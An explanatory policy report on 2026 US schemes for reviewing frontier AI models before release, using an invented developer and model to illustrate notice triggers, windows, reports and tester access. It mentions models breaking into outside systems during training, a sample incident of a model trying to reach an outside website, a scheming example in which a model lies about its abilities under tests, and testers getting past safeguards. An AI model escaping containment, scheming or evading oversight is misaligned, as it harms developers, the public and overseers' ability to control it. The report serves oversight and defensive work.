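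Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people who attended the meetings or heard about them afterwards. The fullest account, Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, says the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The text defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". Taken literally, "national security risk" is broader than the order's threshold, which depends on hacking ability alone. Outsiders can't tell whether the framework therefore covers Alder's pathogen-designing rival after all or whether officials just mean hacking.

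According to the same report, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. During the review, "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean the developer's own employees. If that is right, the framework would restrict companies' internal use of new models, which often begins weeks before release. The order never mentions this effect. It could also make joining quite burdensome, as Alder's engineers would lose the use of their best model for up to a month. The sentence might equally refer to government employees, in which case it is an ordinary security rule.

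Several administration officials would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. Yicai reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was leading the work jointly with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A developer would know from the order who decides whether its model is covered, but not who makes the final judgment on the test results.

### The dispute over secrecy

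On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking for the framework's release, including its standards, requirements, structure and operating details. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for security reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative group Americans for Prosperity.

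Their economic argument is that sharing a framework only with the largest companies could entrench them. Stan (2026) made the same case in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A company that commented on the draft in July can plan its release dates around the review, prepare its security arrangements, and build a list of partners that officials are likely to accept. A smaller company learns about the process from the news, and may lose customers if a bank or hospital comes to prefer models the government has examined. The fact sheet for the order said the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", but showing the rules to some competitors and not others comes close to that, whatever the intention.

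The advantage may be modest. Companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework and so avoid the delay and security costs that the leaders face. Nolan reported a similar argument that leaving out open-weight models could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. Under clause (b)(i), any developer can also ask about its own model, whether or not it was invited to the August meeting. The handicap is probably worst for a company just below the frontier whose next model might qualify, since it has to raise money and sign customers without knowing whether the model will face a month's review.

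The other objection is that nobody can challenge rules they can't read, as Constantin argued in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Five Democratic senators also wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask for its standards, complaining of shifting ad hoc directives. The secrecy would hardly matter if companies that disliked the rules could stay out, but Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Yicai that the arrangement is a "soft compliance" system, in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. The restrictions that the government placed on Anthropic and OpenAI in June make her view hard to dismiss.

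Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticized the framework's secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wants effective rules, objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes regulation, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

When Axios pointed out that the order classified the benchmark but not the framework, the White House official answered that even with unclassified material, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official gave no reason for keeping the framework private. Secrecy is easier to defend for the benchmark. If developers knew the exact tests, they could train a model to score just under the threshold, and foreign hackers would learn which abilities American officials fear most.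 Those risks don't explain why the public can't read the confidentiality rules, the procedure for asking whether a model is covered, or the name of the office that answers.

### Attempts to obtain the text

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, without any legislation authorizing it. This overstates what the order does, since clause (c) denies any such power. The claim better describes what happened to Fable, where the government relied on export control rather than the framework.

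The government responded quickly to the suit and had handed over 132 pages by 15 September. Protect Democracy shared them with the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus, who wrote that they revealed the framework "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then agreed to narrow the request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms of participation in the vulnerability clearinghouse, the documents naming trusted partners, and the legal authority for the scheme.

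On 30 October the government refused to release anything in those categories. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a post on a small AI news blog, summarised the letter and the accompanying index. The index describes each record without revealing its contents:

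| Record | Length | Date | Main grounds for withholding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | 31 July 2026 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 pages | 24 May 2026 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming cleared trusted partners | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security, the same 2015 law, confidential business information |

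The framework's date in this list supports the official's statement that it was ready by the deadline. That had been in doubt because Forlini could not establish in August whether the companies had seen a final text or a draft. The date of the draft order suggests that the White House was already working on a new version three days after President Trump cancelled the signing. The government cited that draft as its record on legal authority because it includes discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that advises on what the executive branch may lawfully do.

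The 28 messages are the most informative item. They began more than a month before the framework was finished, so officials were clearing trusted partners while still writing the rules for doing it. The government says it took the names from confidential customer lists submitted by developers. Clause (b)(iii) refers to collaborating to select partners, but a process in which a company submits its customer list and learns which customers the government has cleared sounds closer to approval, at least for the early stage of a release. The index doesn't record whether officials ever removed anyone from a list.

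The grounds for secrecy also changed between August and October. The official had spoken to Axios as if the framework were unclassified, but the October letter relied on the exemption for classified information and said that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified the text after the request came in, which the rules sometimes allow, or the August remark may have been imprecise. The government also maintained that it could not release any part of the seven pages. That is hard to reconcile with how much unnamed sources had already told reporters about them, though a judge who reads the document might see a reason that outsiders can't.

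In early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions, and the framework's text was still unpublished at the start of December. The September accord on audits and its December deadlines did not change either fact.

### CAISI before and after the order

Until June 2026, CAISI was the obvious place for an American developer to take an unreleased model. It held the access agreements, ran the tests, and sometimes published its findings. The order doesn't mention CAISI. It gives the Commerce Department, acting through CAISI's parent body NIST, a consulting role secondary to those of the Treasury, the NSA and CISA.

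The instruction to pause public reports on models came later that month. Gizmodo, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, tied it to a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much of that work the public sees. The pause was to last while officials implemented the order, and could run until August or indefinitely.

| | Before the order | After the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
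| Main contact for unreleased models | CAISI | CAISI under its own agreements; several offices under the framework |
| Who decides which models qualify | CAISI and each developer, under unpublished terms | The NSA director, for covered frontier models |
| Dangers in scope | Capabilities and safety risks in general | Hacking, in the order; "national security risks", in the reported framework |
| Public reports on models | Occasional | Reportedly paused from June 2026 |

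CAISI has lost authority, but it is less clear that it has lost work. The order does not cancel its agreements, and several of the officials now in charge lack comparable testing staff. CAISI could well be doing much of the technical work under the framework, with the NSA and the White House deciding what the results mean. The agreements also remain the only known route for developers whose models pose dangers other than hacking, or whose models the framework excludes because their weights will be open.

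The shift to the NSA puts reviews in the hands of an agency with far more experience of attacking and defending computer systems than any civilian office, and hacking was the ability that alarmed officials in April. But the NSA also breaks into foreign systems as part of its work, so it has some reason to keep quiet about a flaw that an unreleased model finds. It also rarely explains its decisions in public. Representative Lori Trahan told Nolan that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". She is a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put a civilian-led body in charge.

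## Deciding which models are covered and when notice is due

A developer can join a notice scheme in good faith and still tell the government nothing if none of its models meet the trigger, the test for whether the scheme covers a model. It can also give notice too late for officials to use it. The schemes of 2023 to 2026 handle these two problems differently, and some of their triggers are now outdated.

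### Comparing a model with the frontier

The 2023 White House commitments defined the models they covered by comparison with existing ones. The companies that signed in July made promises about models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then meant GPT-4 and its rivals. The eight companies that joined in September signed a different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which covered models more powerful than any the company had already produced. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets the two wordings side by side. The wording probably changed because the September group included IBM and Adobe, whose models were well behind GPT-4. Under the July wording, their promises about particular models would not have applied until they overtook OpenAI.

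Suppose every model has an overall score. The industry's best model scores 80, and the best one so far from Alder, the invented company, scores 70. Alder's new model, Heron, scores 78, so it is covered under the September wording but not the July one. If the market leader then releases a cheaper model that scores 79, neither wording covers it, although it is more capable than Heron and will probably reach far more people.

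CNAS (2023) noticed part of this problem within days of the July announcement. The commitments left out any new model that was only as capable as GPT-4, and apparently also narrower systems without GPT-4's breadth. The word "overall" makes the second gap worse, because Heron might score 60 overall and still be the best model in the world at finding flaws in hospital software.

Another oddity of the September wording is that it compares a new model with the best one the company has "produced", whether or not the company released it. This hardly mattered in 2023. But in December 2026 Anthropic published a chart that includes three unreleased internal models, the latest well above Fable 5.2, its best released model, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic signed the July version, but a company in the same position that had signed in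 September could release its most powerful product ever and argue that the commitments didn't apply because it had a stronger model in the laboratory.

One advantage of comparison is that nobody has to update the trigger. A scheme that had fixed its trigger at GPT-4's level in 2023 would now cover many ordinary products.

### Counting training compute

A compute trigger replaces the comparison with a number. For the usual kind of language model, the number of operations in the main stage of training is about

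6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the individual numbers in the model's weights, and a token is a word or a piece of one. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case only those count.)

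If Heron has 200 billion parameters and Alder trains it on 40 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Heron is therefore above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in European law and below the threshold of 10²⁶ in California's. Alder can calculate this before training starts. On a cluster that performs 5 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, training takes 111 days. If Alder begins on 20 April, Heron passes 10²⁵ on 13 May and finishes on 9 August. A scheme with the lower threshold could receive Alder's notice in spring, months before anyone knows that Heron is good at finding flaws, but one with the higher threshold would receive no notice of Heron.

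The choice between those lines mattered a lot. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that a line at 10²⁶ could miss capable models and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident out of scope (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June Anthropic has argued for a line at 10²⁵ for large developers. It expects this would affect its own models more than most rivals', because it believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than most company lobbying, but outsiders can't check whether Anthropic does train more efficiently, because large developers usually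 keep their compute figures secret.

A 10²⁶ threshold may still be useful despite Anthropic's statement. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took the statement as bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring compute, and noted that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more. If they did, the threshold would still have covered the models that alarmed officials in 2026.

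The trigger may not cover their successors. Nesov guessed that new training methods in 2026 made each training operation about three times as effective. With an improvement of that size, Alder could train a model as good as Heron with 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. After a second such improvement, it would need only about 5 × 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds, so the trigger would no longer cover a model just as dangerous as Heron.

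Compute thresholds also miss the work a model does after training. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most frontier AI rules assume progress comes from larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to "reasoning" at the time of use. Heron will probably find more flaws in a program if a customer lets it work for a week instead of a minute, but its training compute stays at 4.8 × 10²⁵.

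Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training, but he proposed them for deciding when companies should slow down, not when they should notify anybody. Unlike a count of operations, loss would reflect improvements in training methods. However, Kaplan pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems by being rewarded for success. Much of a model's hacking skill plausibly comes from that stage, so loss would be a poor trigger for a scheme that is mainly about hacking.

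### Measuring what a model can do

The June 2026 order's benchmark tests only hacking ability, so whether a model is covered depends on how well it hacks, regardless of its size or cost. Of all the triggers, this one comes closest to what officials are worried about. It is also the slowest to apply, because nobody can measure an ability before the model has it.

The framework that followed in August seems to make coverage depend again on how a model compares with others. It applies to closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking abilities, according to Ramkumar's (2026) *Wall Street Journal* article, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. Ramkumar's sources expected it to affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but perhaps not Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX.

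A test that covers only state-of-the-art models gets harder to meet as the best models improve. If the best model of late 2027 hacks far better than Mythos Preview, a new model that equals Mythos Preview might no longer qualify, although it could still find thousands of flaws. There is some logic to this, since defenders should by then have used the earlier model to fix many of them. But rural hospitals and small water companies patch slowly, and they would still face an ability that officials had stopped reviewing. With a fixed threshold, almost every new model would eventually qualify, and somebody would have to decide openly to raise the bar. That seems preferable, because it would be clear who made the decision.

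Developers also set their own capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal safety policy, has a "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached this level. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had reached only the level below, "High".

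The phrase "cannot rule out" is worth copying because it requires Alder to give notice until it can rule out that Heron is dangerous, so weak tests lead to more notices. If Alder had to prove the danger first, every weakness in its tests would be a reason to stay silent.

Letting the company set the threshold is a problem because the company can later change it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of models whose abilities surpassed its ability to control them, then withdrew the promise in February 2026. Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if the others carried on.

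Commitments to give notice have also been uneven. In 2024 Pistillo and Stix found that Anthropic had committed, in its policy at the time, to notify the US government if a model needed more than its basic level of protection, but had not specified when. OpenAI's framework contained no such commitment. Yet in August 2026 a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra. So a written threshold can prompt a company to contact officials even where its policy doesn't require it, although one case during a public scandal is weak evidence.

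A scheme should probably use compute and capability for different purposes. A low compute threshold, perhaps 10²⁵ operations, can identify the models that a developer should test carefully during training. The developer can then use the test results to determine which models to report to officials. Some models below the threshold will still be better at hacking than the developer's previous best, so the developer should test those too. McCandlish similarly argued that rules should consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single training run.

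### The exclusion of open-weight models

The June order does not exclude open-weight models. Section 3 of the White House text refers simply to "AI models", and its ban on licensing covers their "publication" as well as their release. The August framework introduced the exclusion. According to Axios, it explicitly states that it does not restrict open models after release.

The White House hasn't published its reasons for the exemption. Ramkumar described it as part of an attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, drew attention to price. A month's delay could well hurt a company that gives its model away and hopes to gain from wide adoption. The framework also fits open models badly because it relies on developers giving a model to the government first, then to selected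 partners, and only later to everyone else, whereas developers of open-weight models often publish them for everyone at once.

A better argument than either of these is that open models may be some months behind the best closed ones. If so, officials will already have seen a given hacking ability in a closed model, and defenders will have had those months to prepare, so reviewing the open model would add little. This argument holds only if the gap lasts and the open model has no special strengths. It therefore doesn't cover the most important case, in which an open-weight model is the first to do something dangerous.

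In that case the exclusion exempts the releases that most need advance review. Nobody can repair or recall published weights, so only a review before publication could change the outcome. The exclusion also gives a developer whose model is close to the threshold a reason to publish the weights, since doing so avoids the review.

The official position on open-weight models may not be firm. The Chinese state news agency 新华网 reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that these models might face review later if they made a breakthrough in capability, and PYMNTS soon afterwards reported a plan to include them. But officials would have to learn of the breakthrough before the developer published the weights, and a developer outside the scheme has no reason to tell them.

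Foreign models are a separate gap, because the framework covers only American models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as applying to open models made by American companies. A voluntary American scheme is unlikely to persuade a Chinese developer to send the NSA an unreleased model, so officials can only download such a model on the day it is released and test it quickly.

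The government could easily avoid delaying most American open-weight releases by asking for notice without a long review. A developer could send its hacking test results two weeks before publishing the weights, and officials could ask for the model itself only if the results were alarming.

### When the 30 days begin and end

The June order's 30-day window ends at a model's release to trusted partners, but news reports often describe it as ending at the later public release, as Holmberg (2026) did in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to partners, on 7 April 2026, so the order's window would have opened on 8 March, while a window ending at public release would never have opened.

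Some industry officials had pushed to cut the May draft's 90-day window to 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR. BGR said the 90-day window was also voluntary, and its managing director, Sean Cooksey, called the signed order "practically the same document" as the draft.

Heron's calendar shows how much the three lengths differ. Suppose Alder will give Heron to ten hospital networks on 17 September and to the public on 1 October. The main stage of training runs from 20 April to 9 August, and Alder then spends about a month on reinforcement learning and safeguards.

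| Length of window | Government receives Heron | Condition of Heron on that day | Days until public release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 3 September | Nearly finished | 28 |
| 30 days | 18 August | Main training done, reinforcement learning just begun | 44 |
| 90 days | 19 June | Just over halfway through main training | 104 |

If Alder misread the order and counted 30 days back from 1 October, it would hand over Heron on 1 September and leave officials only 16 days before the hospitals got it. The 30 days is also a maximum, because the order says "up to 30 days", so a developer that gave officials a single afternoon would comply.

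Ending the window at the partner release makes sense if the partners are well chosen. Thirty days is enough to find flaws in a patient-records program but may not be enough to fix them, and the program's maker can keep working on fixes during the two weeks when only trusted partners have Heron. But the order doesn't define "trusted partner", so it is unclear whether the window ends when a developer shows an unreleased model to a hired red team or a favoured customer, which may happen long before any formal partner programme.

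The pace of releases limits how long a notice window can be. GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra followed 56 days later, on 3 September. Under a 90-day window, OpenAI would have had to submit Astra by 5 June, more than a month before it released GPT-5.6. Officials would have been reviewing two generations of the company's models at once. The gap would have been longer if OpenAI had not postponed GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, but it would have needed to be about five weeks longer to fit a 90-day window.

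Longer notice windows also mean that more models are under review at once. If five developers each release a major model every 56 days, a 90-day window means an average of 5 × 90 ÷ 56, or about eight, models under review at any time. The average falls to just under three with a 30-day window and slightly more than one with a 14-day window. An office with fewer than 200 staff might examine three models properly, but with eight it would probably have to skim most of them, so the extra time would help less than it seems to.

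Delay also hurts users. Holmberg reported that OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 but objected to making such a process the long-term default, saying it "keeps the best tools" from the people who need them. The objection is partly right, even though a company would be expected to object to delaying its own product. Hospitals that could use Heron to find flaws in their own systems must wait too, unless they are on the partner list.

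### Early copies and finished ones

Axios reported that officials at the August meeting told companies to share models as close to public release as possible instead of early versions. This is clearly correct for testing safeguards, because a half-trained Heron has no safeguards yet, and the weak refusal that testers found in September didn't exist in June.

The answer is less clear for discovering dangerous abilities, because an early copy understates what the final model can do, perhaps badly. For example, OpenAI reported that the Astra evaluations indicating a significant advance took place in "the past few days" before 7 August. A 90-day window, counted back from the public release, would have given officials a copy on 5 June, two months before OpenAI saw the results that alarmed it. They might have tested it, found nothing worrying, and relaxed. Even a 30-day window would have opened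 on 4 August, around when the worrying results were coming in.

A finished copy of the model, by contrast, reaches officials after the developer has announced release dates, briefed customers and bought advertising. If the testers find something serious in the last week before release, everyone involved will be under pressure to call it minor.

A developer can tell officials about a model early and hand it over later. Alder could describe Heron when it asks in June whether the model is covered, send its own test results in August, and deliver a nearly finished copy on 3 September. Officials would have three months to recruit testers and contact the makers of hospital software, and the testers would spend their two weeks on a model close to the released version. Alder would also have to report what it changed after 3 September, because if it gave Heron new tools or more training, the testers'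 results might no longer apply to the model that hospitals received.

### Staged warnings

In a paper written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo and Stix proposed a sequence of early warning reports tied to what the model has learned to do. At the time, developers sometimes shared safety information only after release. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o on 14 May 2024 and published its system card 86 days later, on 8 August.

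Pistillo and Stix borrow from nuclear safety, where engineers trace the chain of smaller events that must precede an accident. A dangerous ability likewise depends on simpler ones. Burgling a bank vault, for example, requires picking locks, which requires knowing how locks work and having steady hands. Pistillo and Stix arrange these precursory capabilities in zones leading up to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. The government institute that receives the developer's reports would protect them more strictly as the model's capabilities get closer to the red line, if necessary by classifying them.

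Their worked example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't share. At the near end, the model can reason about itself and about the fact that others can affect it. Further along it can lie about its abilities during tests. Just before the red line it can do these things under strong oversight. The same approach would work for hacking, and Heron's warnings might look like this (the stages are invented):

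| Date | What Alder's tests show | How officials treat the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 June | Heron finds a familiar kind of flaw in a short program | Confidential |
| 20 July | Heron finds an unknown flaw in a real program | Confidential, with a restricted list of readers |
| 25 August | Heron writes working attack code for that flaw | Classified |
| 10 September | Heron breaks into a well-defended test network unaided | Classified, red line reached |

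With a single threshold at the red line, officials would first hear of Heron on 10 September, a week before the hospitals received it. Under the staged version, they would hear nearly three months earlier, on 14 June. That first report would be of little use by itself, but a second one five weeks later would show how fast Heron was improving, which officials need to know in order to plan.

The proposal depends on models gaining abilities in a predictable order, which may not happen. A model could learn to write attack code in the same week that it learned to find flaws, in which case several warnings would arrive together. Developers would also have to agree on the steps. Pistillo and Stix observed that company policies use different thresholds and consider different threats, so a shared list of precursors for hacking would presumably take long negotiations. A rival or foreign spy who got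 hold of a report would also learn which company was about to gain which ability. Pistillo and Stix rely on the institutes' neutrality and security to solve this, but those were easier to assume in 2024 than after the White House divided the work among several offices.

Even so, two or three agreed stages would be better than one. OpenAI's levels are already a crude version of this, and a warning placed between "High" and "Critical" would have reached officials before 7 August.

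### Risk before release

Notice windows and partner lists are based on the assumption that the danger begins when a developer lets other people use its model. The break-ins that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed in 2026 happened earlier, during training or testing. Meta's model was still in development when it hacked an outside system, after a testing company misconfigured the model's internet access, according to a report that Rep. Lieu's office republished as *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

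OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that as models become more capable, the risks of "developing and testing them internally also grow." It had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments, and kept its largest planned run on hold. This was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In October, OpenAI stopped giving frontier models internet access during training, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. By November, it was treating research, internal use and external release as separate stages,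 each with its own safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

So the objection that release is too late has a good deal of truth in it. A notice 30 days before release does not help a company whose servers the model broke into two months earlier. It also misses models that stay inside the laboratory. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discussed one that Anthropic calls Model 2, which scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's own researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic had not released Model 2, so a notice period tied to release would never start, even though the model could still be stolen or misbehave.

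It is less clear that earlier notice would have prevented the incidents. If OpenAI had told CAISI in the spring that it was training a strong model, the hole in its research environment would still have been there. Isolation and monitoring inside the company keep a model from getting out, and officials can't provide those from a distance. But several developers had similar failures within a few months, and an office that heard about the first one promptly could have warned the others to check their own test environments, without naming the company. To do that, it would need incident reports, which are separate from notice of a release.

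Earlier notice would help more with the models themselves. A scheme could ask for it when a developer's staff first start using a model that is clearly better at hacking than the company's previous best. Asking for notice of every experimental version would give officials too many reports, since a developer may save many copies of a model during a single training run. If Alder's engineers began using Heron on 12 August to check their own software, notice that day would come five weeks before the hospitals received Heron, and officials would hear about the model even if Alder later decided to keep it for itself.

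## Deciding what the developer hands over and how it is tested

Whether a timely notice is useful depends on what it contains. The June 2026 order does not list what a developer should send. The August framework might, but it is unpublished, so outsiders can't check. In the fullest public proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) sorted the information into three categories and chose recipients for each.

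| Category | What the developer reports | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development and deployment | Current and planned training runs, data, computing resources, expected uses | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Test results, incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities | Government, other developers in the scheme, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, security standards, screening of staff and customers | Government, other developers in the scheme, independent experts |

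A developer would see its rivals' reports only if it contributed its own, which gives companies a reason to join.

This division suits incidents better than upcoming models. If Heron, the invented flaw-finding model, had broken out of its test environment, every other developer should hear about it at once. But evidence that Heron can find unknown flaws also counts as a risk, so rivals would learn in August roughly what Alder plans to launch in October. Kolt and colleagues would let Alder leave out Heron's architecture, training methods, compute and data. That hides how Alder built Heron, but competitors can benefit greatly from just knowing that something works. Before a release, Alder should probably send its test results only to officials and a few experts, and tell other developers about incidents.

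Not every official needs all the information either. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a developer could report a dangerous ability to some agencies and not others. For example, CISA needs to know which hospital programs are at risk, but Treasury officials don't need the attack code.

Their appendix on hacking is specific enough to work as a checklist, though Alder shouldn't send everything it lists. It includes the locations of the data centers used for training and a list of known vulnerabilities in the developer's software and hardware. That list of vulnerabilities would be useful to a spy, and officials don't need it to prepare hospitals for Heron.

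### A sample notice

Here is a fuller version of the letter that Alder sends on 1 September. The figures are invented.

> **To:** Frontier model desk. **From:** Head of model safety, Alder. **Date:** 1 September 2026.
> **Handling:** Items 2 and 4 are for named cybersecurity staff only.
>
> 1. **Model and dates.** Heron is a general-purpose model with closed weights. We used 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train it. Our engineers have used it since 12 August. Ten hospital networks (list attached) will receive it on 17 September and the public on 1 October.
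> 2. **Abilities.** Heron found unknown flaws in 14 of 40 real programs, compared with two for our previous model. On 25 August Heron wrote working attack code for one flaw. We stopped each run after 24 hours.
> 3. **Gaps in our tests.** We have not tested patient-records software, or customers who pretend to be hospital staff.
> 4. **Safeguards.** Heron refuses to write attack code for unverified users, and a filter checks its answers. Outside testers got past both in three of 200 attempts. We have fixed two of the three weaknesses.
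> 5. **Incidents.** On 2 August an early copy tried to reach an outside website, but our firewall blocked it.
> 6. **Access.** From 3 September, twelve named testers can use Heron with and without safeguards on our servers. The accounts expire on 1 October. We will tell you within a day if we retrain Heron or give it new tools.
> 7. **Requests.** Please tell us by 10 September which software makers to warn. We answer the number below at any hour.

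Item 3 may be the most useful, because with it the testers would have gone straight to the patient-records program and the weak refusal. The comparison in item 2 also matters, because officials can't interpret "14 of 40" on a private test without knowing the previous model's score.

Alder's lawyers may want to cut both. If criminals later use Heron to attack a hospital, the hospital could cite the letter to show that Alder knew of a weakness and released the model anyway. Kolt and colleagues list this legal exposure among developers' main worries, and add that a duty to disclose test results could discourage some companies from testing thoroughly. They propose a legal safe harbor for companies that report, but only legislation could provide it, so a voluntary scheme can at most promise to keep the letter confidential.

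### From documents to weights

How much officials can find out beyond the letter depends on what else Alder hands over.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into black-box (testers see only what goes in and comes out), grey-box (they see some of the model's internal workings) and white-box (they see all of them). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses similar labels but adds "outside-the-box" access, which includes training details, versions without safeguards, and fine-tuning, meaning extra training on the tester's own data. Charnock and colleagues class versions without safeguards as black-box and fine-tuning as grey-box. Two parties could therefore agree to "grey-box access" and disagree about whether it permits fine-tuning, so an agreement should list the specific items it covers.

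| What Alder hands over | What testers can learn | What Alder risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents only | What Alder tested and chose to report | A leak of its plans and known weaknesses |
| Ordinary use | Whether a customer can get past the safeguards | Early news of the product, but little else |
| Use without safeguards | What Heron can do for someone who defeats the safeguards | A tester, or a thief with a tester's password, could use it for attacks |
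| Fine-tuning | Which abilities a little extra training would bring out | Testers could make a more dangerous Heron or reveal how to bypass its safeguards |
| The weights | Almost anything, including internal signs of deception | Theft of the whole product, with no way to recall the copy |

Because refusals hide what a model can do, the largest practical gap is between ordinary use and use without safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that required writing a demonstration attack for a software flaw when its normal safeguards were on, and 92% in the configuration that OpenAI offers to vetted defenders, which relaxes some safeguards.

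Testers learn even more if they can see the probabilities from which a model picks each word. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that Heron answers a question with a particular dangerous recipe. Testers would have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With the probabilities, they can calculate the chance from a single pass through the model, provided they already know the recipe's wording. Charnock and colleagues warn that the same probabilities can also reveal details of the model's size and architecture.

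Documents are much more useful when testers also have access to the models. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave government testers models with every level of protection, the design of its safeguards, a list of known weaknesses, and live scores from its classifiers, the filters that detect forbidden content. Testers can tell from a falling score that an attack is nearly working. OpenAI gave UK AISI similar help, and UK AISI said the work required this depth of access.

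It seems fair to give testers these privileges, because testers may have a week before a release, while criminals can keep trying for months afterward. But criminals have none of these privileges, so the weaknesses found this way may be unrealistic. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) acknowledges that some of them would be much harder for an outsider to find. Testers should therefore report which privileges each attack needed.

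Neither company's list mentions fine-tuning or weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access to internals as "highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. Charnock and colleagues would match access to the size of the change: ordinary queries and brief documents for a minor update, some access to internals for a significant increase in ability, and full access when a release decision depends on the results. Heron would need at least some access to internals.

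### Protecting what the developer shares

Most of the risks in the table shrink if Heron stays on Alder's servers. The testers connect through an interface that runs their experiments, including some on the model's internals, and returns the results. Alder can watch for misuse and shut off an account. Charnock and colleagues list further precautions used in audits in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each tester's job requires, logs of who opened which file, and nondisclosure agreements. For the most sensitive documents, Alder could provide a reading room on its own premises and escort visitors.

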